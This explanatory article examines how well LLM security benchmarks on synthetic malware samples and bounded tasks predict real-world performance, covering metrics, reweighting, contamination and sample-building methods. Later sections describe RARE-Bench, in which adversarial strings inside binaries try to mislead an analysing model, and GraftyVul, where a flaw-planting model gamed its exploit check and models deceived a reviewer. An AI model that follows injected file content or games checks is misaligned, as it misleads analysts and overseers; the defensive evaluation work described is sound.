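# How well security tests of language models on synthetic samples predict results on real malware and agentic tasks

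## What these tests measure and why they use synthetic samples

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving an outsider control of a computer. Malware analysis means finding out what a suspect program does, where it came from and how much damage it could cause. Security teams use the findings to decide whether to block a file, which other machines to check and how to clean up. Researchers and companies now use large language models for parts of this work, and often test them on harmless programs and short tasks with a definite end.

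A *synthetic sample* is a program, log or file made for a test rather than collected from real attacks or real use. An *inert sample* is a synthetic sample that imitates features of malware but is harmless. A *bounded task* is short and has a fixed input, a fixed set of permitted actions and a predefined end. All of these make testing practical, but each leaves out something that real work contains.

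### What an analyst does with one suspicious file

The analyst usually has the file only as a binary, the machine code that a processor runs, without the source code. Reverse engineering is working out from the binary what the program does. In *Mastering 4 Stages of Malware Analysis*, the security trainer Lenny Zeltser arranges the work as a pyramid, with fully automated scans at the base, then examining the file's static properties, then observing the program as it runs, and finally reading its code manually at the top. The higher levels take more time and rarer skills, and many investigations end before anyone reads the code. Analysts move back and forth between levels because a finding at one suggests what to look for at another.

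Static analysis means examining the file without running it. A quick first step is listing its strings, the pieces of readable text inside it, which may include a web address or the name of a file the program creates. A disassembler translates the machine code into assembly language, a line-by-line notation for the processor's instructions. A decompiler reconstructs something close to source code.

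Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching which files, processes and network connections it touches. The analyst does this in a sandbox, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a controlled environment that restricts what a program can do and isolates it from other applications on the machine. A sandbox can also return to a known good state every time it starts. Watching may not be enough if the program tries to contact a server that the lab does not have, so the analyst can set up an imitation of that server and run the experiment again.

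Malware authors try to frustrate this work through packing and obfuscation. Packing means compressing or encrypting an executable, usually so that the original code appears only in memory once the program runs, according to *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE uses the wider term obfuscation for encrypting, encoding or otherwise disguising a file's contents to make it hard to discover or analyse. Neither proves that a file is malicious. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) reminds analysts who work with AI that clean software uses packing too. He also tells them to ask whether a claim rests on a string, on code capable of the behaviour, or on observing the sample do it.

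Malware analysis ends in a verdict, malicious or benign, and a report. Zeltser's *A Report Template for Malware Analysis* has places for the malware family, the analyst's confidence in that identification, the program's capabilities, and the indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file hashes and IP addresses that other defenders can search for. It also has a section for anything the analysis could not resolve. A test that scores only the verdict measures almost none of this.

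### Where a language model comes in

In the narrowest role, a model answers questions about output that a tool has already produced. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) ran real malware in a sandbox and asked models 609 multiple-choice questions about the resulting logs. The models worked from the logs alone and ran no tools. They got credit for a question only if they chose all the correct options and no wrong ones, and the models of that time answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly. A test can use real samples without setting realistic work, or the reverse. Here the malware was real, but the questions did not come from an actual investigation. A language model drafted them, and human experts then checked and edited them.

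A model can also act as a classifier. It receives a file, or data that tools have extracted from it, and labels the file malicious or benign.

The widest role is that of an *agent*, a language model that runs tools, such as a scanner, in a loop and reasons over each result to choose its next action. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, contrasts this with a bare model, which takes one prompt and returns one response. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the *scaffold*. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype agent that runs decompilers and other tools, then delivers a verdict and a report.

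The word "agent" needs checking wherever it appears in a claim, because Nie and colleagues found that some papers apply it to a single model with tools and others to a team of models with planners, critics and memory. Zeltser recommends that a human analyst verify the findings and take responsibility for the conclusions, even when the agent plans the work and runs the tools. A test of the model alone does not measure how well the analyst and agent perform together.

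### Why testers write their own samples

The most obvious reason to use synthetic samples is safety. An agent may well run the program it is analysing, and a hole in the sandbox matters much less if that program cannot do damage. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) built SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test whose malware consists of synthetic implants. Implants are programs that an attacker leaves on a victim's machine, and the synthetic ones behave maliciously without causing real harm. But making a sample harmless can make it either harder or easier to detect than real malware. It may lack the code that would have convinced an analyst it was malicious, or it may imitate that code so crudely that it is easier to spot.

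Testers who write their own programs also avoid legal questions about other people's software. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests agents on crackmes, small puzzle programs that people write for others to reverse-engineer. It excludes commercial software, the circumvention of copy protection and any real target. David and Gervais can release everything for the twelve programs they wrote, including the source code, but they had to record origins and licence terms for eight public ones. They also warn users not to treat success on the test as authorisation to analyse third-party software. Because of this caution, the test leaves out proprietary programs, which make up a good part of what reverse engineers face.

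Testers who write their own samples know the right answer, which is harder to establish for malware than for most things people test models on. Microsoft notes that malware classification has no automatic check. Only expert review can confirm a verdict, and many features, such as protection against reverse engineering, can appear in both malicious and harmless programs. David and Gervais use the program itself to check answers. The agent has to find a password, file or key generator that the original program accepts, and a scoring script outside the agent's reach tests it. For key generators, the script uses usernames the agent has never seen, so code that only repeats one worked example fails.

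This kind of marking is very reliable because a machine can check whether a program accepts a password. But it moves the test somewhat away from judging whether a program is malicious, which can depend on who installed it and why. David and Gervais say explicitly that their test is not one of malware analysis.

Synthetic samples are also repeatable. A generator with a fixed seed (the starting value for its random choices) rebuilds exactly the same programs, and a new seed produces new programs of the same design. But programs from one generator share patterns, so an agent might do well by recognising the template. A fixed set of samples also does not make the whole experiment repeatable, because the company behind a model can change or withdraw it.

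*Contamination* is the presence of test material, or recognisable relatives of it, in a model's training data. Spence and colleagues argue that reverse engineering tests are unusually sensitive to it, because much of the work is finding out a program's purpose, and a model that recognises the program already knows it. In their view, small changes to a public program do not help, because its overall architecture stays recognisable. A program written from scratch and kept private avoids the problem, but not all programs labelled "synthetic" are made this way. Spence and colleagues count 39 of the 48 programs in one earlier test as slight modifications of open-source projects. However, real malware often has known relatives, and analysts use overlapping strings and reused code to identify its family. A test that removes all familiarity therefore takes away help that a model would legitimately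 have when analysing real malware.

Low cost, the last of the usual reasons, applies only to small samples. The twelve programs that David and Gervais generated have between 17 and 54 lines of code each, and an attempt at one cost between $0.14 and $0.86 on average, depending on the model. Experts spent over 5,000 hours building SRE-Bench's 19 programs, which average about 16,900 lines, and the software that protects and grades them. Spence and colleagues accepted the expense because they believe that skill on toy programs does not predict skill on programs of realistic size.

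Testers use bounded tasks for similar reasons. David and Gervais allowed five minutes, three submissions, a fixed set of tools and no network, which keeps runs cheap and comparable between models. For everyday work, Zeltser similarly recommends asking the agent bounded questions, such as what one function does, because the answers are easier to check. But an investigation consists of many such questions, and somebody has to decide which to ask. Tight limits can also make a model appear less capable than it is. David and Gervais do not intend five minutes to approximate an expert's session on the hardest programs, and they note that their command-line setup may understate performance on work that depends on graphical tools or an analyst's long-lived notes.

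### Precision, recall, false-positive rate and prevalence

For puzzle programs it is enough to count the solved ones. A classifier can go wrong by missing malware or by raising false alarms, and a single number hides which of the two it does. Suppose a model judges 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious (the figures are invented):

| | Model flags as malicious | Model passes as benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
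| Malicious files | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign files | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All files | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of cases in a stream that have a given property, such as being malicious. In this example, 100 of 1,000 files are malicious, so prevalence is 10%. *Recall* is the share of malicious files that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 80 of 98, or about 82%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign files that the model flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%.

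The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. The 18 false alarms are 2% of the benign files but 18% of all alarms, and the analyst who works through the alarms will notice the second figure. Accuracy is even less useful, because a model that called every file benign would classify 90% of them correctly without catching any malware, compared with 96.2% for this model.

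Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so adding more benign files of the same kind changes neither. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on prevalence as well as on the model. Readers need to know the mix of files to interpret a precision figure.

### Internal and external validity

A test result can be internally valid, meaning that the feature under study caused it, and still be useless in other ways. If a model misjudges more programs after the tester adds misleading text to them, the cause may be the meaning of the text, or the model may cope badly with longer and messier input. To find out, the tester needs a *matched control*, a version of the sample that lacks only the feature under study. Here, that would be the same program with harmless text of the same length in the same place. Malware from a real incident does not come with a matched control,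 which is a large part of why *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses synthetic programs for RARE-Bench, a set of test programs in clean, control and adversarial versions.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for samples, tasks and settings other than those tested. The *target setting* is the real files, work and conditions the tester wants to learn about. Strict control tends to improve internal validity but reduce external validity, because it removes variety.

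GPT-5.5, the best of the three models David and Gervais tested, solved 11 of the 12 generated programs but only 3 of the 8 public crackmes under the same rules. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 of the 12 and 2 of the 8. The public programs are puzzles that hobbyists wrote as exercises, so the scores fell even without a move to real malware. Every failure on the public programs was a timeout with nothing submitted, so the models might have solved more with a longer limit. Eight programs is also a very small sample.

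Predicting results in the field from such a score may involve three kinds of extrapolation. The first is from synthetic samples to malware written to work against victims and get past defenders. The second is from the tester's chosen mix of files to the proportions in a real stream. The third is from bounded tasks to *long-horizon tasks*, such as a full investigation or an exercise on a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attack and defence), which have many dependent steps and in which early errors or findings affect later ones. Santos-Grueiro leaves all of this open for RARE-Bench, as the experiments did not measure how common the attacks are in real malware, how an agent's memory drifts over long use, or what happens when the agent may use any tool it likes. Closing one of these gaps does not close the others, because a test on real malware can still have the wrong proportions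 and a long exercise with an agent can still run on synthetic files.

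## Stating what a score is meant to predict

Which of these gaps matters depends on what the tester wants the score to predict, so the tester should write that down before looking at any score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

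Stating the claim before seeing the score matters because one score can fit many claims. Suppose a model correctly labels 47 of 50 generated programs. That result could mean that the model recognises malware, that it recognises only malware without packing, or that it recognises only the output of one generator. These claims lead to different predictions about the next file from a customer's laptop. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes this problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations can fit rival predictions equally well. Reynolds adds that more test items made by the same narrow rule may not help distinguish between them. A tester who chooses the claim after seeing the score will be tempted to choose the broadest one. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers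 mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

### The five parts of a testable claim

The claim "models can analyse malware" is hard to test because almost any result would support it. The table fills in the claim's five parts for a hypothetical company that wants to check email attachments.

| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | "malware" | Windows programs, malicious and benign, that the company's email filter held back in March |
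| Task | "analyse" | Label each file malicious or benign |
| Model and scaffold | "models" | One dated version of one model, in one named agent with a decompiler and a sandbox |
| Conditions | none given | One attempt and 20 minutes per file, no internet access |
| Outcome | "can" | The label matches the experts' verdict for at least 90% of malicious and 98% of benign files |

Reynolds uses a similar list: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Here the period appears in two rows, as the month of the files in the first and the date of the model in the third.

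A tester needs a rule for deciding which files count, because the word "malware" doesn't provide one. A tester who uses an existing collection adopts the rule its creators used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets. It gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam would not predict how it handles large numbers. A malware collection may have the same problem if the lab that built it kept only the files it could unpack and label with confidence.

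NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two ways to read a test score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because the test contains only a sample of that population, so one model may be clearly ahead of another in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When the samples are synthetic, the "similar questions" are just more programs from the same generator, so neither figure measures performance on real malware.

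The task should be stated just as carefully, because different tasks can share a label. Answering multiple-choice questions about a sandbox log and delivering a verdict and a report on an unknown binary are both called "malware analysis". Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

The model and scaffold belong in one row because the score measures them together, along with any people who took part. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about medical trials. A trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that was tested. It does not show that the model would do well alone, because the benefit may have depended on the clinicians correcting its errors. Likewise, a malware test in which an analyst reviews every verdict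 does not support a claim about a filter that blocks files on its own.

Test conditions can change a score as much as a better model would. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested a coding model on hacking challenges and reported pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that attackers have multiple opportunities. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An analyst who runs an agent once per file has only the 10% chance of success. Running it ten times would not help much either, unless the analyst could tell which of the conflicting verdicts was right.

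A score must predict the outcome that matters to the user, and two good figures can both fail to measure it. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. If the tool silently omits a decisive case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos are defective, even though both figures are true. Similarly, a model could label files well and analysts could catch nearly every invented IP address in its reports, but neither figure would show how often a report omits a server that the malware contacts.

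### Reweighting a score for a different mix of files

Once the claim names the files, the tester can convert a score on one mix into a prediction for another:

expected score in the target setting = sum over sample types of (share in the target × score on that type)

A hypothetical test has 50 files, 40 unprotected and 10 packed. A model gets 36 of the unprotected files right, a score of 0.9, and 3 of the packed ones, a score of 0.3. Its overall score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If 80% of the files in the target setting are packed, the same model's expected score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, solely because the mix of files is different.

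With two types, the drop equals the change in shares multiplied by the difference in scores, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If either is small, reweighting hardly changes the overall score. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) contains a real example from MMLU, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects. An older model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 0.797 when every subject counted equally and 0.776 when 23 scientific and quantitative subjects counted double. The ranking of the models did not change. Packing could easily make a bigger difference than academic subject, but readers can't check this if a tester publishes only the overall score.

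Theory also gives a reason to expect equal weights to overstate a model's performance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents a model's knowledge as points along a line, with larger errors in the wider gaps between them. A benchmark with equal weights counts each gap once, but a user's task is more likely to fall in a wide gap. If the points are scattered at random, the average error in use is twice the benchmark's average error. The factor of two follows from the assumed geometry and was not measured, so it should not be applied to malware scores.

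The formula works for any score that is an average over files, such as accuracy. It also works for recall if the shares are calculated among malicious files only, and for the false-positive rate if they are calculated among benign files only. Precision needs a different formula because it depends on the prevalence of malware.

Testers can avoid sorting files into types by hand. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes a system that predicts a model's score on one programming benchmark from its results on another, which it weights by comparing the two benchmarks' prompts. This method still relies on the same two assumptions as the simple formula.

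### When the reweighted score is wrong

Reweighting assumes that the score on each type stays the same in the target setting, and that the test included every type found there. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes both assumptions in its formal definition of a deployment-weighted score.

The score on a type of file changes when the label covers different files in the test and in real use. Suppose all ten packed test files used one well-known packer that the agent's tools can sometimes undo, while real attackers use packers of their own. If the score on packed files falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected score is 0.26 instead of 0.42. The test can also underestimate the score. If the tester wrote an unusually difficult packer and the real files mostly use common ones, the score on packed files might be 0.6 and the expected score 0.66. Splitting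 "packed" into narrower types reduces this problem but leaves fewer test files in each.

In this example, the prediction for a target that is 80% packed depends mainly on ten files, which is too few. If the model had got five of them right instead of three, its test score would have risen only from 0.78 to 0.82, but the prediction would have risen from 0.42 to 0.58. A tester who knows the target mix in advance should therefore include more of the common target types in the test.

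If a type is missing from the test, the formula has no score to use for it. Suppose the target is 20% unprotected programs, 60% packed programs and 20% malicious scripts, and the test left out the scripts. With scores of 0.9 on unprotected programs and 0.3 on packed ones, the tested types contribute 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36. The scripts could add between 0 and 0.2, so the prediction is a range from 0.36 to 0.56. Dropping the scripts and rescaling the other shares would give a single figure, 0.45, but this assumes that the model does as well on scripts as on the average of the other types.

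Medical researchers make equivalent assumptions when they apply a trial's result to a new group of patients. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) notes that they can use the weights to check whether the trial covered every kind of patient, but describes the other key assumption as untestable. Malware testers are somewhat better placed because they can score the model on a few dozen real packed files and compare that with its score on synthetic samples, if someone can establish the right answers.

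### Claims that go further than the test

Reweighting adjusts only the mix of files. It cannot help if the model, the input or the reason for the score differs from what the reader assumes, and security papers often leave these unclear. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, all of which relied on language models for their main contribution. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately, then discussed their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers judged at least likely to be present. The six research topics did not include malware analysis (vulnerability detection was probably the closest), so the percentages may differ in that field.

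In 47.2% of the papers, the authors drew conclusions about models they had not tested. This includes papers that were only partly affected, such as those with vague statements about what "LLMs" can do. The figure is rather uncertain because the reviewers agreed less about this pitfall than about any other, with a score of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

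Failing to name the exact model was even more common. This problem fully affected 73.6% of the papers, and none of them discussed it. To test its effect, Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate speech detection experiment from a paper that had identified its model only as GPT-4. One version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. The second version also raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 96% compared with 87% for the first. A reader who knew only the name "GPT-4" could not tell which result to expect.

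A third of the papers had a problem with context truncation, which means cutting an input because it is too long for the model. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection, eight used at least one model that could take no more than 512 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That limit would truncate about half the vulnerable functions in three common datasets, but Evertz and colleagues did not measure how much the scores would improve with the full text. Current models accept far longer inputs, but decompiled programs can also be very long, and a scaffold may shorten a tool's output before the model receives it, so a test on 50-line programs would not reveal truncation problems.

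Spurious cues are features that correlate with the right answer in a test but have nothing to do with the task. The reviewers found them in 31% of the papers, though they judged most of these cases only likely. Evertz and colleagues cite earlier work in which models got top scores on vulnerability benchmarks even after researchers had removed the structure of the code. Those models could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. If a test's malicious programs all share a naming style, a model can score well by recognizing that style, which won't help it detect real malware that lacks it.

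Contamination also inflates scores. Evertz and colleagues trained a small code model, CodeT5+, to detect vulnerabilities, then repeated the training with 20% of the test data mixed in. This raised its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) by 0.08 to 0.11. They present their case studies as illustrations and warn against treating them as general effect sizes, so this result doesn't justify subtracting 0.1 from another model's score.

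### What to put in a scope statement

A scope statement goes next to the score and tells readers what the testers did under each of the five headings. Evertz and colleagues recommend giving the exact model identifier, how and when the researchers accessed it, and the share of inputs that exceeded its limit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a study should specify what further evidence would extend its findings. For the invented test of 50 files, the statement might read:

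> The agent correctly labelled 36 of 40 unprotected Windows programs and 3 of 10 packed ones. All 50 came from one generator, and the 10 packed programs used the same packer. The testers ran the model version named above through its developer's API on 3 March. They gave it a decompiler and a sandbox, and allowed one attempt and 20 minutes per file. The scaffold shortened the decompiled code of six files. The test included no scripts or documents. Predicting the agent's accuracy on customers' files would require the share of each file type among them, and results on real packed programs whose verdicts experts have checked.

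The counts for each type are the most useful part because readers can use them to reweight the score for their own files. The last sentence is there so that readers don't treat the reweighted score as established.

A report can acknowledge a limit without estimating how much it affects the score, as Meta's does. Meta states its test conditions clearly: ten attempts per challenge, 15 minutes per attempt, and only two tools, a Bash shell for typing commands and a Python shell for running code. It checked the time limit and found that more time brought negligible additional success. It also acknowledges that having only two tools may understate what the model could do with better ones, that the challenges leave out important areas of security work, and that none of them reproduces a full corporate network with active defenders, but it doesn't estimate the effect of these three limits. The model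 solved 10 of the 40 challenges in one public set, and a reader cannot tell whether proper reverse-engineering tools would have raised that to 11 or to 30.

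## Building synthetic samples with known answers

A count such as "36 of 40 correct" is no more reliable than the answer key. Testers make their own samples largely to get a reliable key, but how much they know about a sample depends on how they made it. Each method can also leave traces, called artefacts, that let a model reach the answer without the skill being tested.

| Method | What the tester knows | Artefacts to look for |
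|---|---|---|
| Inert stand-in | What the program does on the inputs the tester tried | Harmful code that is missing or switched off |
| Small puzzle program | Which answers the program accepts | Shared templates, near-identical sizes, published solutions |
| Flaw planted in real code | Where the flaw is and, after a test, an input that triggers it | Odd names, new imports, placement in much-used code |
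| Flaw or program written by a language model | Only what a separate check confirms | Sudden changes of style, contrived flaws, the answer left in the code |

### Inert stand-ins and puzzle programs

An inert sample imitates malware without doing harm. It might contain code that unpacks itself, or a handler for an attacker's commands that never runs. The tester can run the sample on fixed inputs and record exactly what it does, but whether to label it malicious is less clear. A program with a disabled command handler is harmless, yet an analyst who found one on a company laptop would be right to report it. Inert samples are therefore better suited to questions about particular facts, such as whether the program sends data anywhere, than to the question of whether it is malicious. Because real malware has to work, the disabled code may also reveal that the sample is synthetic.

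With a puzzle program, the tester knows which passwords it accepts, and there is little else to judge. The artefacts mostly come from the template. Ten of the twelve programs that David and Gervais generated are between 14,416 and 14,432 bytes long, because the fixed parts of the file take up most of the space. This does no harm in a test that consists only of puzzles. But if a tester used such programs as the malicious half of a test and took the benign half from elsewhere, a model could sort the files by size. (Purpose-built programs need not be this small, as those in SRE-Bench show.)

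Another problem with published puzzles is that people post the solutions. In capture-the-flag challenges, the solver must recover a hidden string, called the flag, from a program. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 88 of these challenges from two public collections, picoCTF and the harder NYU-CTF. They first gave models the challenge descriptions without the programs. Claude Opus 4.7 still reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly (apparently two of 27), while no model reproduced a complete NYU-CTF flag. This check catches contamination only when a model remembers the flag, and a model may remember how to solve a challenge without remembering its flag.

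Benkraouda and colleagues took the challenges that each of three models had solved, renamed them or reworded their descriptions, and ran them again. The solve rate fell by at most 5 points on picoCTF and by 8 to 30 points on NYU-CTF, which they take as a sign that the models rely on surface cues. The true effect is probably smaller, because they had run each challenge only once, and a model that solves a challenge half the time will fail about half of the reruns even if the wording stays the same. They did not rerun the same challenges unchanged to measure how much of the drop was due to chance.

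A high "reverse engineering" score on picoCTF may also reflect very little reverse engineering, because many of the challenges come with source code. Only 6% of successful picoCTF runs involved disassembling or decompiling anything, compared with 64% on NYU-CTF.

### Flaws planted in real programs

A *planted flaw* is a vulnerability or backdoor that the tester inserts so that the right answer is known. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists several ways to plant one, from injecting malicious code to systematically imitating common programming mistakes. The surrounding code is real, unlike in puzzle programs, but the flaw may still be unusually easy to find.

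The clearest evidence for this predates language-model agents and concerns fuzzers, tools that feed a program generated inputs until it crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time in total. In 16 of their 20 target programs, taken from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs. The same programs contained 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

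Bundt and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the bugs' locations. LAVA, the tool that planted most of the bugs, traces a program as it processes a sample input and inserts bugs along the path it takes. LAVA can then confirm that each bug causes a crash, but the bugs end up in code that fuzzers reach easily. For one image decoder, the competition's organisers instead planted 97 bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, and the fuzzers found one. Testers who plant bugs in such hard-to-reach code are less certain that the bugs are real. These 97 came without triggering inputs, so some may be impossible to trigger.

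Which artefacts matter depends on the tool being tested. LAVA's early bugs used helper functions with "lava" in their names. These names don't affect a fuzzer, but they would immediately reveal the bugs to a language model with access to the source code. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) points to a similar problem in the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of more than 80,000 small flawed programs whose file names state the type of flaw. Renaming the files is easy, but it would not remove them from the training data of existing models.

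Samples built carefully by hand can also contain artefacts. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source server software, compiled it and gave agents the binaries without source code. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor in one web server within five minutes. It noticed that a library imported a function for running shell commands, then traced the call to a function whose name, which mentioned checking a debug header, had survived compilation. An attacker might well have chosen a less revealing name.

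Real code can also make a planted flaw harder to recognise. In another server, Claude Opus 4.6 found the instruction that ran the attacker's commands but dismissed it because that software has legitimate reasons to run commands. A 50-line puzzle has no legitimate activity that a backdoor could be mistaken for. The best model solved 49% of the tasks, though there are only 33, according to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*.

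Grabowski and colleagues also tested models on unmodified binaries, and the models reported problems 28% of the time. Those reports are false alarms only if the original software is clean. That is a fairly safe assumption for backdoors in well-known open-source projects, but much less so for ordinary bugs, which most large programs have.

Researchers can also put real bugs back into programs where they had been fixed, which gives them natural flaws in known locations. *The Impact of Magma* (2026) describes a benchmark for fuzzers that does this with 118 bugs in seven widely used programs. The method is weaker for testing language models, because the original bug reports and repairs are public and a model may have learned from them.

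### Samples written by a language model

A language model can plant flaws much faster than a person, but someone still has to confirm that the flaws exist. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model to rewrite source files from GitHub so that each contained one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities. They scored other models against the list of flaws they had requested. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 46% in C files with nine. They conclude that models tend to stop after finding a few problems.

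That may be right, but their procedure includes no check that the rewriting model planted all nine. If it planted only six, a perfect detector would score 67%. Pushkar and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses: sudden changes of style may reveal the inserted code, and they only assume that the original files had no vulnerabilities.

Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) put much more effort into checking their samples in *GraftyVul*. Their system adapts a vulnerability found in commercial software to fit a different, working program. It hides a secret string in the program, and a second model writes an exploit to steal or alter the string. The system accepts the exploit only if it fails on the original build and succeeds on the one with the added vulnerability. The program's existing tests must also still pass, and a reviewing model must judge the added vulnerability to be a faithful copy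 of the original.

Of 1,361 completed attempts, 301 passed all these checks, but people who inspected the 301 found that 89 contained no genuine vulnerability. The model planting the flaw had found the secret string and copied it into its new code, where the exploit could retrieve it. All 89 had correctly passed the before-and-after check, because the exploit worked only on the altered build, but the check could not establish that the cause was a realistic weakness. In a separate trial, Ram and colleagues told the planting model to write an obviously contrived flaw and deceive the reviewer, and a third of the attempts passed.

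*OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of detecting insider threats from company records, limits what the language model writes. A conventional program simulates the company and fixes the events and the right answers, and the model only puts the records into prose. The prose may still sound artificial, but the model's mistakes cannot change who did what in the simulation.

### How RARE-Bench builds its comparisons

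Santos-Grueiro's RARE-Bench uses inert programs to test whether a model trusts the content of a file more than it should, which is a narrower question than whether it can detect malware. The strings and decompiled code that the model reads come from whoever wrote the file, who may be an attacker. A model that trusts them too much might treat text inside the file as an instruction from the analyst, count one string shown by three tools as three pieces of evidence, or store an unproven suspicion as a confirmed finding. Security companies have reported real malware that tries to exploit such trust.

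Each base program is a harmless C program, such as a configuration file parser. Santos-Grueiro compiled each one for Linux in several versions. The clean build is the original. The adversarial build contains something meant to mislead the model, for example in a string or symbol name. The control build contains harmless extra content in a similar position.

The first of the three RARE-Bench studies shows why the control is needed. In the simplest setup, the models completed their analysis task for 91.9% of clean builds, 86.2% of adversarial builds, and 79.4% of control builds. Success was lowest on the control builds, so extra clutter, rather than the misleading content, may explain much of the drop from clean to adversarial builds. A control can also be a poor match. In the second study, the control for repeated evidence had the right number of records, but they were less closely tied to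 the false claim, so Santos-Grueiro left it out of the main comparison.

A script checks that the versions of a program still behave alike by running each build on fixed inputs and comparing its output, its exit status (the code it returns on finishing) and any declared side effects. Without this check, a model that changed its verdict on the adversarial build might be right, because the program's behaviour might have changed. All 120 builds in the first study passed. The check covers only the chosen inputs, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that the builds are equivalent in every respect. The builds also differ in thousands of bytes, so a model that changes its answer is responding to the whole build as the tools present it, not necessarily to one altered string.

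Each adversarial build has a target, which is the specific false claim or unsafe action the content is meant to produce, and a rule for recognising it in the response. Quoting or rejecting the misleading text does not count as being misled. Fixing the targets in advance stops a researcher from searching the responses for anything that resembles a successful attack. Santos-Grueiro did this for the second and third studies. For the first, he wrote the list of targets after collecting the responses but before analysing them, and he calls those results exploratory.

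Excluding responses that are malformed or inconclusive can change a result considerably. Suppose a model makes an unsafe proposal in 15 of 40 sessions and produces unreadable output in another 10. The rate of unsafe proposals is 37.5% (15 of 40) with the unreadable sessions included and 50% (15 of 30) without them. Santos-Grueiro keeps such responses in the denominator, whereas David and Gervais exclude runs with unresolved infrastructure errors.

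Keeping unreadable responses counts them as failed attacks, which can understate the success rate. In the example, the true number of successes could be anywhere from 15 to 25 of 40. Santos-Grueiro therefore repeated the first study's analysis, counting every undecided response as misled, and the order of the setups he was comparing hardly changed. In the second and third studies, every analysed response was readable. He discarded one early batch of tool sessions because a provider had rejected the required response format before running its model, then reran both models with a corrected format.

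### Three studies with different results

The three studies used different programs and addressed different questions. The table gives one result from each, all for adversarial content meant to influence the model.

| Study | Programs and models | What the model received | Misled by adversarial builds |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Broad study | 30 programs, 4 models | File content mixed into the prompt | 38 of 480 |
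| Holdout | 20 new programs, 2 models | File content mixed into the prompt | 35 of 40 |
| Tool loop | 16 new programs, 2 models | Structured records from analysis tools, over two turns | 0 of 32 |

The broad study ran 120 builds through four models, four ways of presenting the file, three tasks and two repeats, for a total of 11,520 model calls. With the plainest presentation, the models affirmed the target in 38 of 480 adversarial cases, or 7.9%. This rate overstates the effect of the attack, because models sometimes reached the same false conclusion about a clean build. In the 437 pairs where the answer was clear for both the adversarial build and its clean twin, the models affirmed the target for 35 adversarial builds and 18 clean ones, a difference of 3.9 percentage points.

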